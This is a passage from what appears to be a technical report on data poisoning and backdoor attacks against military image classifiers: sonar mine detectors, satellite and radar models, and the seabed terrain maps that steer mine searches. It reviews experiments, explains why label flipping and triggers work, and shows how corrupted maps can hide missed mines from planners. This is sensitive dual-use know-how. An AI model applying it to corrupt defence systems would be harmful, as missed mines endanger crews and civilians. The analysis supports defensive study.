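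The percentages are relative to the number of true targets. At −50%, the researchers relabelled half the targets as background. At +50%, they relabelled background images as targets until the number of images labelled "target" had grown by half. They ran every setting ten times, each with a new random split of training and validation images. Five of the networks started either from random values or from pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while CLIP was always pretrained. In total, they trained 1,210 models.

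The validation labels stayed clean. The researchers kept whichever version of each network did best on the validation images, so the clean labels helped them avoid versions that had learned the errors. Gerg and Cowen describe this as a best case. An attacker who reached the archive before the developer split it could corrupt the validation labels too.

The researchers used three measures, all with correct labels:

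- AUROC on the real test images.
- The area under the precision-recall curve, also on the real test images. This summarises how many of the flagged images are really targets as the classifier is made to find more and more of them.
- Accuracy on 60,819 synthetic images, averaged over a series of thresholds. The researchers made these images by blending three target shapes into real seabed from the test set.

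Relabelling targets as background caused the largest drops in the precision-recall score and in accuracy on the synthetic targets, while relabelling background as targets caused the largest drop in AUROC.

Both extremes involve about 346 wrong labels, but they damage the training set differently. At +50%, a third of the images labelled "target" are really background. At −50%, every "target" label is correct, but half of the targets are labelled as background, which lowers the scores of similar objects. This difference may explain the split between precision and AUROC, because precision depends heavily on whether the clearest targets score higher than the few most mine-like rocks, whereas AUROC gives equal weight to every background image. The experiment did not test this explanation.

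All the synthetic images show targets, so false alarms could not lower the score, and a network that labelled everything "target" would get a perfect one. Averaging over thresholds also makes the measure sensitive to the size of the network's scores. If the thresholds were evenly spaced and every score halved, the measured accuracy would fall by about half, even if the ranking stayed the same. The formula therefore predicts a loss of accuracy after targets are relabelled.

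The fall in AUROC and in the precision-recall score is more informative, because both depend only on ranking, and random errors would not change the ranking if data were unlimited. With about 690 training targets, the networks became worse at telling targets from background. Neither measure shows how many mines a network would miss at a fixed threshold. That number could be very large at −50%, where the formula puts even an unmistakable mine at the one-half mark. The networks' scores would follow the formula only approximately, because their training rule gave extra weight to hard examples.

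Pretraining on photographs helped at every level of error, although its advantage in AUROC shrank as false targets increased. A navy that rejected outside models for fear of hidden tampering would lose this protection. Of the networks tested, ConvNeXtSmall had the highest AUROC at every error level, with or without pretraining. Among networks trained from scratch, DenseNet121 did best on the other two measures.

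Gerg and Cowen changed labels at random, so the errors were spread across all kinds of target. An adversary could concentrate the same number of errors on one shape, and the experiment does not measure how much worse that would be.

Later sonar research has dealt with ambiguous or scarce labels, not hostile ones. *Addressing Seabed Characterization as Fuzzy Deep Learning Segmentation*, which uses synthetic aperture sonar, links some puzzling errors in seabed maps to giving mixed seabed a single fixed label, and proposes graded labels instead. *RSOD* addresses the problem that non-experts struggle to label sonar images precisely, and rates the reliability of model-generated labels. A search in December 2026 found no published sonar experiment in which researchers deliberately chose wrong labels to do the most harm.

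### The claim that 48 labels hid the trucks

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) used about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne, taken from *MELAUDIS* (Parineh, 2024), a public collection of traffic sounds. Dahme converted each recording into a spectrogram, an image of how the energy at each pitch changes over time, and trained a small network to sort the images into six classes. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%.

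Dahme then relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset. The poisoned networks misclassified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while Dahme reports about 0% for the clean network. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme concludes that ordinary accuracy checks would not detect the attack, and uses the result to argue for digital signatures on training data.

The 0.5% figure understates the attack. The training set held about 182 trucks, so the 48 changes affected 26% of them. Dahme also calculated the 0.5% from the whole dataset, including the recordings kept for testing. The poisoning rate among the training examples alone was probably nearer 0.7%.

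With r at 0.26, the formula predicts that the network would call a truck a car only if its true probability of being a truck were below 0.68. For the network to go from calling almost no trucks cars to calling nearly all of them cars, almost every truck would need a probability between 0.5 and 0.68. A small network trained on 182 trucks need not match the ideal, but such a shift would be a very large departure from it.

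The unchanged accuracy is a bigger problem for the claim, because it suggests that the clean network already misclassified most trucks. If the clean network had recognised them, a poisoned network that misclassified 95.7% of them would have had a reported overall accuracy about 2.6 percentage points lower.

The clean network's overall score makes that plausible. Labelling every vehicle a car would be right 84.4% of the time, and the clean network did only 3.2 points better. If it classified every car correctly, it recognised only about one in five of the other vehicles. Before the attack, it may have been labelling trucks as buses, which would fit the figure of about 0%, or labelling many of them as cars. Dahme does not give the clean network's accuracy for each class, which would distinguish these possibilities.

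Larger attacks had no larger effect. With 96 changed labels, the networks classified 94.9% of trucks as cars, and with 192 the figure was again 95.7%. Dahme interprets this to mean that 48 labels were already enough for the full effect. The same flat pattern would appear if the networks were misclassifying trucks for some other reason. The largest attack cannot have happened as described, because the training set contained fewer than 192 trucks.

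Dahme ran each setting with only three random seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for the main result is 88% to 100%. The test set also contained few trucks. In a second version of the attack, Dahme added a white square to the poisoned spectrograms as a trigger, and the network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars whether or not the square was present. That percentage equals 37 out of 39, so each truck probably accounts for about 2.6 percentage points.

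A more convincing test would report the clean network's results for each class, use many more seeds and include attacks on five or ten trucks, where the formula predicts little effect. Without one, the truck result is not a sound basis for predicting how many mines a sonar classifier would miss after a similar attack.

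## Hidden triggers in satellite, aerial and radar images

A backdoor causes errors only when an image contains the trigger, whereas wrong labels alone affect every object of the targeted kind. Most of the published evidence on overhead images comes from optical images, with a little from radar.

### How a network learns a trigger

In the most common version, the attacker adds the same mark to some training images and changes their labels to the class the attacker wants the model to report. Suppose an attacker marked 100 of the roughly 690 mine images in the NATO sonar training set and relabelled them as background. If the network could not detect the mark, the changes would act like random labelling errors in 14% of the mine images, and an unmistakable mine would score about 0.86.

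A network that can detect the mark can do better by scoring marked mines 0 and unmarked mines 1, because every marked mine is labelled "background" and every unmarked mine is still labelled "target". Training pushes the network towards this solution because it reduces the mismatch between scores and labels. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of that mismatch, would average about 0.41 per mine image if the network ignored the mark, and could fall close to zero if the network used it. The mark predicts the label better than the mine's shape does, since the mark goes with "background" every time and the shape goes with "target" 86% of the time.

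A mark works less well as a trigger if it also occurs naturally. If another 300 mine images, all correctly labelled, happened to contain something similar, only a quarter of the mines with the mark would have the label "background". The network would learn to score mines with the mark at 0.75 and would still report them.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that the model must also be flexible enough to learn both the real task and the backdoor. But the attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model, because ordinary training on the poisoned data teaches it the backdoor.

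### The attacker's two aims

Let f be the classifier, x an image whose true class is y, T(x) the same image with the trigger added, and t the class that the attacker wants. The attacker tries to keep both of these probabilities high:

- Clean accuracy: P[f(x) = y], which should stay close to that of an unpoisoned model.
- Attack success rate: P[f(T(x)) = t], measured on images whose true class is not t.

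*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) sets out both aims, and *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still defines a successful attack in the same way. An attacker who can corrupt only the data does not control what training optimises, but does not need to, because the developer's own procedure reduces the total error over clean and triggered images.

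Testers leave out images of the attacker's target class t because a model should assign those to t anyway. If the target class were trucks and a third of the test images showed trucks, a trigger with no effect would appear to succeed a third of the time.

### Early experiments on land-use images

The first tests on overhead images date from 2022. In a doctoral dissertation, *Deep Learning from Space*, Brewer (2022) planted a backdoor in networks trained on two optical datasets, one of roads and the other UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs of the United States sorted into 21 types of land use. Brewer also published the experiments as an article with Jason Lin and Daniel Runfola. According to *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), in the UC Merced test the researchers added a visible pattern to some images, changed their labels and trained VGG-16, a standard image network,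 on the altered and unaltered images together.

The attack success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending strongly on which classes the attacker targeted and on features common in satellite images. The trigger was a white square. A plausible reason for some failures is that pale roofs and other bright rectangles are common from above, which would make the square a less reliable clue. Because the rate varied so widely, an average would not reliably predict the success rate for any particular pair of classes.

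Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, compared the white square with a trigger that people can hardly see. Their method faintly blends the broad light and dark areas of a second picture into each image without changing the image's fine detail. They used UC Merced and AID, a collection of 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes, and trained on half of each. They poisoned 30% of the training images and changed each poisoned image's label to the next class on the list. The table gives the range over four networks.

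| Trigger | Dataset | Training images | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | UC Merced | 1,050 | 45–86% | 4–14 points |
| White square | AID | 5,000 | 94–100% | 0–2 points |
| Faint blended picture | UC Merced | 1,050 | 88–92% | 2–3 points |
| Faint blended picture | AID | 5,000 | 97–98% | 0–2 points |

Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong answer on a triggered image as a success, so their figures include mistakes the network would have made anyway. This makes little difference to the results in the table, but it matters for weaker attacks. A third kind of trigger, which slightly warps the image, had a success rate of 21% on one UC Merced network. That network misclassified 17% of clean images, so the trigger added about 4 percentage points.

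The white square trigger worked much better on AID than on UC Merced. One likely reason is that the network had to learn a separate exception for each class, and AID had about 50 poisoned examples per class, compared with about 15 in UC Merced. The datasets also differ in resolution and image size, so this comparison can't establish the cause. If the number of examples is the reason, a developer with few images may be harder to attack at a given poisoning rate, but the poisoning would also do more damage to the model's accuracy on clean images.

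The faint trigger covers the whole image, so an attacker could not produce it by placing an object on the ground. The attacker would have to alter each new image between the sensor and the classifier. Liezenga and colleagues consider this unrealistic in a military setting because imaging equipment and data are secured. An intruder with that much access could also erase a ship from the image, although this might be easier to notice than a faint change.

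### Poisoning with correct labels

In all of these experiments, an auditor who rechecked the labels would find the relabelled images. Clean-label poisoning avoids this because the attacker alters images slightly but leaves their labels correct. To hide mines, for example, an attacker could add the trigger only to images of empty seabed, which analysts have correctly labelled "background". The attacker hopes the network will learn to associate the trigger with background and then dismiss a mine that appears with it.

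This is harder because the training images push the network less strongly to learn the trigger. With cross-entropy, each image pushes the network roughly in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. If the network already scores an image of plain sand at 0.02, the gap is still only 0.02 after a trigger is added. A mine that scores 0.95 and has the false label "background" leaves a gap of 0.95, nearly 50 times as large. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes one way round this. The attacker also distorts the poisoned images so that their real content is harder to learn from, which makes the trigger more useful for classifying them.

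Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, tested a simpler form of the attack on optical satellite images of Shanghai. Their network had to decide whether an image contained a building, and the attack was meant to make it miss buildings. They left the labels unchanged and added patches only to training images without buildings, keeping the patches off water. In testing, they put the patches on roofs. They added all the patches digitally, but in places where someone could have laid out a real one.

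The researchers call the result "a very weak attack". The clean network was about 93% accurate. They tried two kinds of patch at four poisoning rates from 1 to 30%, and the most effective combination reduced accuracy on patched images to about 83%. In the other seven cases, accuracy was between 96 and 101% of the clean network's. The largest drop came at the lowest poisoning rate, the opposite of what one would expect if the network had been learning the trigger. The researchers had designed the patches to fool a similar network without any poisoning, so part of the drop may have been an evasion effect.

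Lanier and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the failure. The network may not have been accurate enough to learn a backdoor, or small differences between the patches may have prevented it from learning a consistent signal. It may also have been able to classify the images from the absence of a building, without using the patch. This last problem is the small-gap problem, and an opponent who stages scenes for a satellite would face it too.

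Stronger clean-label methods exist for ordinary photographs. Liezenga and colleagues warn that these methods need fewer poisoned images than the visible patches in TNO's own test and would be harder to spot by eye, so they would pose a much greater risk if attackers could adapt them to object detectors. Research in that direction has begun at sea level. *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025) considers clean-label attacks on systems that detect buoys, vessels and kayaks for autonomous ships.

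### More ways to be wrong

A classifier that gives each image a single label can fail only by choosing the wrong one. An attacker could make an object detector miss an object, report one that does not exist, confuse two classes or draw a box in the wrong place. *OOBA*, a 2026 attack designed for object detectors used on overhead optical images, both shifts boxes and changes classes. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a 50-pixel shift would put a vehicle 15 metres from its true position, even if the detector classified it correctly.

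A seabed classifier may use semantic segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel. This gives the attacker still more choice. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four basic errors, which the table illustrates with seabed examples.

| Error | Example on the seabed |
|---|---|
| One object becomes another | The model labels a mine as an old anchor |
| An object becomes background | The model labels a mine as sand |
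| Background becomes an object | The model labels a patch of sand as a mine |
| One background becomes another | The model labels ripples as flat sand |

Two refinements make a backdoor harder to discover. An attack can affect only the object that has the trigger, not others of its class. It can also require a second condition, so that a trigger works on a red car, for example, but not on a blue one.

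The researchers tested the four basic errors on optical images of street scenes, using three segmentation networks. The attack success rate was 91 to 98%. Clean performance, measured as the overlap between predicted and true areas averaged over the classes (1 is perfect), depended on the network. One network stayed within 0.01 of its clean score of 0.63. Another fell from 0.59 to as low as 0.49, which a developer with a clean model for comparison would probably notice.

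These high figures also come from classes that the researchers chose because the networks already treated them as similar. When they tried to make other objects disappear into the road, the attack succeeded on 94% of cars but only 73% of trucks, 41% of motorcycles and 1% of trains. This spread is close to Brewer's range of 0 to 100%, although the recent work used a different task, different networks and a more sophisticated attack.

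Dräger and colleagues had earlier tested attacks on segmentation, using aerial photographs of the German town of Vaihingen and satellite images of Zurich. They aimed to make the network mislabel every pixel, and with their faint trigger it mislabelled 85 to 90% of them. The white square, which had worked well on AID, caused errors in only 16 to 42% of the Vaihingen pixels, and the lower figures may be mostly ordinary mistakes. A small mark gives the network little information about pixels on the far side of the image. An attacker trying to hide one vehicle would not need to influence those pixels, so this result does not rule out a local attack.

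Models that combine sensors can also be backdoored. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes an attack on models that use both colour and thermal images, aimed at a single chosen object. In practice, the attacker would need a trigger that shows up in both kinds of image or a model that relies mainly on one of them.

### TNO's test on military vehicles

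Among the optical experiments, TNO's comes closest to a military application. Its dataset has 1,456 images of cars, military trucks and tanks, with 2,438 labelled objects. Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned two detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on clean and poisoned versions of the dataset. They added a digital patch to each poisoned image and changed its labels to "military truck". They measured how often each detector misclassified objects as trucks when every test image contained the patch.

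The table shows the range over nine patch sizes. The clean score is F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found. A perfect score is 100%.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | Not applicable | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |
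| YOLOv10 | 0% | Not applicable | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

The attack's higher success rates always came with a sharp fall in performance on clean images. The same type of attack had done better on general photographs. With 30% poisoning, it reached success rates of 48.5% against YOLOv3 on COCO and 75.7% on the smaller VOC2007 dataset.

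The label-flipping formula may explain why the detectors also misclassified many clean images as trucks. If 40% of the car images are labelled "truck", a classifier that ignores the patch should score a clear picture of a car 0.6 for "car" and 0.4 for "truck". An ideal classifier would still label it "car", but the margin is small, and a real network trained on a few hundred examples could easily misclassify it.

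The individual results also suggest general damage to the detectors. At both 20% and 30% poisoning, the YOLOv10 detector with the highest attack success rate was also the one that did worst on clean images. The highest success rate overall, 52.2%, is an exception. It came from a detector that scored 71.5% on clean images, the second best of the nine YOLOv3 detectors at that poisoning rate. This result is the best candidate for a real trigger effect, but it is one of 45 results that vary erratically with patch size. Training a detector on the same wrong labels without any patches would show how much the patch contributed.

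The test also differs from overhead surveillance. Most of the images show vehicles from the ground, and the vehicles fill much of the frame.

### What a camera records of a real trigger

A digital trigger can be identical in every image, but a physical trigger's appearance changes with distance, angle and weather. A panel one metre square covers about 11 pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels, 4 pixels at 50 centimetres and a single pixel at one metre. Any pattern finer than a pixel blurs into an average colour.

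Noise makes small marks even less reliable. Suppose the panel is 10 units brighter than its surroundings and random noise changes each pixel by about 10 units. If the panel covers 11 pixels, averaging them reduces the noise to about 10/√11, or 3 units, and the panel stands out, but if it covers only one pixel, the noise is as large as the difference in brightness. A larger panel would solve this problem for the attacker, but analysts would be more likely to see it.

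The viewing angle changes the shape of the mark. A flat panel on a roof looks half as deep from 60 degrees off vertical as it does from directly overhead, and a panel on a vehicle turns with the vehicle. Shadows, dirt and haze change the mark's brightness. The network must have learned a signal broad enough to cover these variations but rare enough to be absent from ordinary scenes. The trigger's position can also matter. When Zhang and colleagues moved it from the car to elsewhere in a street scene, the rate at which it hid the car fell from 94% to 70%.

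Physical triggers can still work. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,800 images and video frames in which everyday objects such as T-shirts and hats triggered a detector to miss its target. The attack was harder when the attacker could only supply data than when they controlled the training. When the developer fine-tuned a model that already had the backdoor, the attack succeeded 78% of the time on average. That result matters for militaries that build on outside models, but a hat would fill roughly one pixel in a good satellite image. Abbasi and colleagues likewise conclude that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

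The closest evidence from overhead images comes from evasion attacks, which mislead a model without poisoning it. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), researchers put physical patches on or near cars, which significantly reduced a detector's performance on images taken from above. The experiment shows that an overhead camera can record a patch well enough to affect a model, although the researchers identify atmospheric conditions as a particular difficulty for satellites.

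### Radar

Backdoor research on synthetic aperture radar images began much more recently than research on photographs. In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe their work as the first attempt to design a backdoor attack automatically for radar image classification. They used MSTAR, a US Air Force collection of radar images of ground targets, and FUSAR-Ship, a collection of ship images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3.

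Zeng and colleagues start with random changes to pixels, then search for a better trigger with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The search favours triggers with a high attack success rate and a small visible change, and it limits how far the poisoned model's classification error can differ from the clean model's. They report that, in tests on six types of network, their attack was more successful and less visible than five earlier ones.

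This is evidence that networks can learn triggers from radar images despite the speckle. It does not show that anyone could produce such a trigger outside a computer, because the method changes pixel values directly. Ordinary paint, which can make a pattern for a camera, does little to a radar echo, so a physical trigger would have to change how an object reflects radio waves. Its appearance would also depend on the viewing angle. A flat metal surface can look bright from one direction and almost vanish from another, so two radar images of the same vehicle can differ more than two photographs would. An attacker with access to the image files would avoid these difficulties, but would need that access again each time they used the trigger.

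### The gap in sonar evidence

A search of research papers and the web in December 2026 found no published experiment that planted a trigger in the training data of a sonar model. Most work on attacks against sonar concerns evasion. *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023), for example, studies altered inputs to models for passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses. It does not cover seabed images or corrupted training data.

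Research on other kinds of sound gives only indirect evidence. Dahme cites earlier work in which researchers planted backdoors in audio models using ultrasonic triggers. Dahme's own trigger, the white square, had no measurable effect.

The learning mechanism does not depend on the sensor. If a mark appeared consistently in sonar training images with a false label, a network able to detect the mark could likewise reduce its training error by using it. Aubard and colleagues name noise and limited training data as challenges to the robustness of sonar models. Noise could make a backdoor less effective by hiding a faint trigger, but a small dataset could make one easier to plant, because an attacker would need to change only a few files to corrupt a large share of the mine images.

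A physical trigger would be difficult to keep consistent in sonar images because the length of its shadow changes with its distance from the sonar. If a sonar is 10 metres above a flat seabed, a feature 20 centimetres high casts a shadow 40 centimetres long when the shadow ends 20 metres away, and 1.2 metres long when it ends 60 metres away. In a system like the one Gerg and Cowen used, the trigger would also have to lie close enough to the mine to fall within the same image chip.

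## How a corrupted seabed classifier misdirects a mine search

An attacker could make a navy miss mines by corrupting its seabed classifier rather than the model that detects mines. Planners and underwater vehicles use a map of the terrain to help decide where to search again. If a poisoned classifier labels difficult ground as easy, a vehicle may search that ground only once.

### Why mine hunters map the terrain

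Analysts recognise an object in a side-scan sonar image partly by its shadow, and sand ripples cast shadows too. Crawford and Skarke explain in *Automatic detection of sand ripple features in sidescan sonar imagery* that the ripples' shadows combine with the object's and distort or break up its outline. Even trained operators then miss more objects and raise more false alarms. According to *Seafloor Description in Sonar Images Using the Monogenic Signal*, mine-like textures and dense clutter also raise the false alarm rate of recognition software. The director of NATO's mine warfare centre points out in *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges*, published by Marine Technology News, that every false alarm takes time to rule out.

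In *Sea-floor characterization related to object-detection performance of sonar systems*, Tellez and Papili (2017) used three synthetic aperture sonars to look for exercise mines and other objects on the Belgian continental shelf, and found that how hard a target was to detect was related to the environment around it. Williams (2015) notes in *Through-the-Sonar Seafloor Characterization Using Lacunarity* that the seafloor often changes within metres, so a few sediment samples cannot describe a whole search area.

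Planners need to estimate in advance how many of the mines a search will find. Gazagnaire, Beaujean and Stack (2007) point out in *Combining Model-Based and In Situ Performance Prediction* that if the seabed is worse than planners assumed, the search falls short of its goal, and if it is better, they spend effort they could have used elsewhere.

The US Navy has long used bottom type to plan mine searches. The National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) describes MEDAL, a planning aid that sorted 70 kinds of sediment into 15 categories for its sonar performance model, and into mud, sand or rock for the worksheets that naval doctrine required. MEDAL also took in data on roughness and clutter. *A Roughness Estimation Algorithm for Sidescan* (Layne, Sample and colleagues, 2007) notes that estimating these by hand can be slow and inconsistent, which is a good reason to automate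 the work.

Vehicles can now use such estimates during a mission. Saebo describes using information from a performance tool called MCM Insite to adapt the search pattern of a Norwegian HUGIN underwater vehicle. The 2025 UDT conference talk *An effective survey methodology for SLOC and CUI using through-the-sensor performance estimation* presented performance measures as both an aid for operators and part of the vehicle's autonomy. If the operator's display and the vehicle's autonomy rely on the same corrupted estimate, the display is not an independent check on the vehicle.

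### Measuring detection with simulated objects

*Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for a vehicle to assess terrain from side-scan sonar images. Most of the team worked at SeeByte, a target recognition company.

Their first method measures how well the vehicle's own recognition software would find an object at each place on the seabed. Sea trials cannot provide such a detailed map because, as *White Paper Performance Analysis Testing* (2013) notes, some use only a small number of targets. With ten targets and a true probability of detection of 0.6, chance alone would typically shift the measured figure by about 0.15. The method uses many simulated objects instead:

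1. Software estimates the height of the seabed at each point in a real sonar image.
2. It places a digital model of an object at random locations and traces the paths of the sound to work out the object's highlight and shadow.
3. A generative neural network adjusts the result to resemble images from the sonar in use.
4. The recognition software searches the altered image. Since the positions of the inserted objects are known, the vehicle can count hits, misses and false alarms.
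5. The vehicle repeats the process with new locations and averages the results into a map.

If the software found 30 of 50 objects inserted around one spot, the estimated probability of detection there would be 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.07. In the researchers' example, detection was worse in marine growth than on flat seabed, and fell with distance from the sonar, where shadows cover more of the ground. The process takes between half a second and a minute for an image made from 1,000 pings, fast enough to run on the vehicle.

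SeeByte built this method into Neptune, its software for autonomous vehicles. The operator sets a threshold for acceptable detection, and at the end of the mission the vehicle returns to the areas where detection fell below that threshold. Guerneve and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated mission, so their paper does not show how many more mines the extra passes would find at sea.

An earlier NATO method, described by Gazagnaire and colleagues, also inserted targets into side-scan images, then calculated separate detection and false alarm probabilities for flat sand, ripples and complex seabed. In such a system, a wrong terrain label leads planners to use the wrong probabilities, even if those calculated for each seabed type are correct. Performance estimates can also be uncertain. *Towards Real-Time Search Planning in Subsea Environments* (2017), for example, plans searches using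 a link between sonar data and mine-hunting performance that it calls notional.

### Naming clusters of seafloor texture

The second method produces a seabed classifier without anyone having to label thousands of images. Software cuts random three-metre squares, or snippets, from a large collection of side-scan images. A pretrained neural network turns each snippet into a list of numbers that describes its texture. A clustering algorithm, K-means, then groups similar snippets around a chosen number of centres.

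An operator looks at the most typical snippets in each cluster and gives the cluster a name, such as "flat", "sand ripples" or "marine growth". Several clusters can share a name, and the operator can reduce the whole scheme to "complex" and "non-complex". During a mission, the vehicle labels a new snippet x in two steps:

- Find the cluster k whose centre μₖ is closest to the snippet's texture, φ(x).
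- Look up the operator's name for cluster k.

Guerneve and colleagues tested the method on six simulated side-scan datasets, each with a different seafloor. They compared the classification of each snippet with the dataset it came from and measured a precision of 85%. Most of the errors came from acoustic artefacts, such as the strip of open water that appears in a side-scan image before the first echo from the seabed. The researchers also tested the method on real images. They report that outside sonar experts confirmed the match between the operators' labels and the classifier's, but give no percentage.

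The 85% figure measures how well the software separates one simulated seafloor from another, not whether operators name the clusters correctly. If someone swapped the names of two clusters after the test, the grouping would be just as precise, but the map would be wrong wherever those two seafloors occurred.

### How the terrain map could go wrong

A search in December 2026 found no published attack on either kind of terrain system. The weaknesses described here are therefore inferred from how the systems work, and no experiment has measured how easily an attacker could exploit them.

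The cluster names are the most obvious weak point of the second method. If the cluster for marine growth is named "flat", the vehicle mislabels every patch of seabed that falls into it. An attacker who wanted to hide one shape of mine by label flipping might have to change dozens of labels, but renaming one cluster would mislabel a whole type of terrain. An operator could also misname a cluster by accident. Zidi, De Salve and colleagues (2026) note in *GeoCAM* that even trained experts find it difficult to classify seafloor habitats reliably from side-scan sonar alone, because different materials can return similar echoes and the images have no colour.

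Corrupting the snippets would probably have less effect than changing a cluster's name, because each cluster's centre is the average of all its members. Suppose texture were a single number, with flat sand centred on 0, marine growth centred on 10 and the boundary between them at 5. If an attacker supplied a quarter of the snippets in the flat cluster, all with a value of 4, its centre would move to 1 and the boundary to about 5.5. Only marine growth with values between 5 and 5.5 would then be misclassified as flat.

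Seabed classifiers that learn from labelled examples are more exposed to label flipping, particularly if they need few labels. In *BenthicDINO*, Hamoda, Rajani and Gracias (2026) first trained a model on unlabelled side-scan images. The model then mapped seafloor habitats almost as well with 10% of the available labels as with all of them. This saves a lot of labelling, but an attacker would need only a tenth as many false labels to corrupt the same share of the labelled data.

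False labels could move the boundary of even a simple classifier. Williams measured texture in synthetic aperture sonar images by dividing the variance of the pixel values in a 2 m by 2 m area by the square of their mean. In one image, ratios from 0.3 to 0.8 roughly corresponded to benign seabed and ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 to seagrass. Williams set these boundaries by hand and suggested that future work could learn them from labelled images. If enough of the seagrass in those images were labelled "benign", the learned boundary could rise from 0.8 to 1.2 and the seagrass class would disappear.

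Some labels are wrong even without an attacker because the seabed looks different from different directions. Crawford and Skarke studied side-scan images of ripples about 1.9 metres apart in Brest Harbour, France. The ripples were clear when the sonar travelled parallel to the crests and almost invisible when it travelled across them. Travelling across the crests is better for finding mines because the sonar's beam then runs along the ripples, so they hide less. But if the map labels the area flat and omits the sonar's heading, a later vehicle might travel parallel to the crests and miss objects among them. Guerneve and colleagues found a similar effect and recommend two passes at right angles.

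When passes over the same patch of seabed produce different labels, the software can choose either the most common label or the most complex one. The second rule is safer for finding mines because one correct "marine growth" label overrides any number of false "flat" labels, but it also lets a single false "marine growth" label send the vehicle back unnecessarily. Neither rule helps if every pass puts the patch in the same misnamed cluster.

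The insertion method does not use cluster names, but the inserted objects must be realistic. An attacker who could alter the digital model, or the data used to train the generative network, might make these objects brighter than real mines or give them sharper shadows. The recognition software would then find them more easily than real mines, and the map would overstate the probability of detection. More insertions would reduce the random error in the estimate without correcting this bias. A developer could also introduce the bias by accident, for example by training the recognition software on objects from the same generator.

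### How many mines the search would miss

An invented example shows how such errors could affect a search. Ten mines are spread evenly over an area that is 60% flat and 40% complex, so on average six lie on flat ground and four on complex ground. A single look detects a mine with probability 0.95 on flat ground and 0.6 on complex ground. The vehicle searches the whole area once and then the complex ground again.

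If the looks are independent, the chance of missing a mine on complex ground twice is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. With a correct map, the average number of missed mines is therefore

6 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.16 = 0.94

Now suppose that a corrupted classifier labels half the complex ground as flat. The vehicle searches that half, which holds two mines on average, only once. The true number of missed mines rises to

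6 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.42

Planners who trust the map believe eight mines lie on flat ground and two on complex ground, so they expect to miss only 0.72 mines (8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.16). Because of the map's error, the search leaves more mines behind than it would with a correct map, yet looks more successful.

The table adds two other cases. In the last one, the terrain map is correct, but the inserted objects are too easy to find, so the software estimates the probability of detection on complex ground at 0.85 when it is really 0.6. Because the vehicle returns only to areas below 0.8, it does not search that ground again.

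| Case | Ground covered, as a multiple of the search area | Missed mines planners expect | True average of missed mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 1.4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Half the complex ground labelled flat | 1.2 | 0.72 | 1.42 |
| Half the flat ground labelled complex | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Detection on complex ground overstated | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.90 |

The corrupted insertion model does the most harm because it cancels all second looks. Planners would expect to miss 0.90 mines, close to the 0.94 expected with an uncorrupted system, so the forecast would give them little reason to suspect a problem.

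Planners also could not detect the false terrain map from the number of mines they find, unless they knew the real total. When half the complex ground is labelled flat, the search finds 8.58 mines on average. Planners who believe this is 92.8% of the mines would conclude that there were about 9.2 in total and that about 0.7 remained.

These figures depend heavily on assuming that the looks are independent. If ripples hid a mine on the first pass and the vehicle returned on the same heading, they could hide it again. In the extreme case where a second look finds nothing new, the search misses 1.9 mines with either the correct or the false terrain map, because the cancelled looks would not have found any more mines. A second pass at right angles is more likely to add information, although a poisoned recognition model could make the same mistake on both passes.

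### Safe routes through mislabelled ground

The missed mines are also concentrated on the mislabelled ground. In the example with half the complex ground labelled flat, the search clears about 86% of the mines overall but only 60% of those there. Hammond, Midtgaard and Connors (2021), in *A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting*, explain that NATO has traditionally measured success by percentage clearance, the average probability of clearing a mine over the whole area, which can hide large local differences.

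Hammond and colleagues instead divide the area into two-metre squares and estimate the probability that a mine remains in each one. Each square has its own probability of detection, which other software derives from the sonar data. This makes the estimate much more detailed, but also sensitive to local errors in that software. If a square produces no contact, the probability that it still contains a mine is almost proportional to the chance that the sonar would have missed one. Using 0.95 for a square where the true probability of detection is 0.6 therefore understates the remaining risk by a factor of about eight.

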